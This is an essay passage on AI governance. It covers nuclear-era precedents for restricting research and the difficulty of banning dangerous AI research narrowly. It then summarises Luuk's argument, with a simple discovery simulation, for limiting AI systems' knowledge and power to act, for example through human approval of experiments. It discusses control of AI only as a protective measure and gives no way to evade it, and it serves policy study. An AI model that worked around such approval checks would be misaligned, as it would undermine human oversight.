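Precedents for controlling research come mostly from the nuclear field. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. American courts never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A gentler example is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. Governments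 could offer similar help to AI researchers whose work they ban.

Far more people do AI research than ever designed nuclear weapons, and the dangerous part of their work is much harder to identify. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea and want a ban on dangerous AI research to be as narrow as possible. But nobody knows where an undiscovered paradigm will come from, so a narrow ban may miss it. A ban broad enough to be reasonably safe would probably cover much of the research on how brains learn, which doctors need for treating brain diseases. More careful drafting can't resolve this conflict, because it comes from not knowing what the dangerous idea is.

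### Limiting what AI systems can do

One critic, Luuk (2026), argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that even a superintelligence can do little without the right information and the power to act. He would concentrate on restricting those two things, whatever paradigm a system comes from. For example, a laboratory might require human approval before a machine could start an experiment.

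He tested this with a simulation of agents searching for useful discoveries. At each step, an agent picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random, with a chance *r* that it is useful. The more intelligent agent finds its next useful idea faster by a factor of

[β₁ + (1 − β₁)*r*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*r*].

If β₁ is 0.9 for a superintelligence, β₂ is 0.1 for an ordinary agent, and one idea in ten is useful, the factor is 4.8. With these values of β₁ and β₂, it cannot exceed 9, however rare useful ideas are. In a simulated digital world, the superintelligence finished 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary agent, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required slow authorization.

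The limit of 9 follows from how Luuk defined intelligence. His agents choose from a fixed set of ideas, and every test takes the same time for every agent. A real superintelligence might think of ideas outside the set, or find a quicker test. So the simulation illustrates his argument more than it supports it.

Luuk's approach still has an advantage against unknown routes to dangerous AI. A company that makes dangerous biological materials can check every order without knowing whether a person, a language model or some new kind of AI placed it. These checks could remain useful even if every attempt to prevent dangerous AI failed. Luuk acknowledges that they offer the least protection against what an AI can do entirely on computers, which includes hacking and most AI research.
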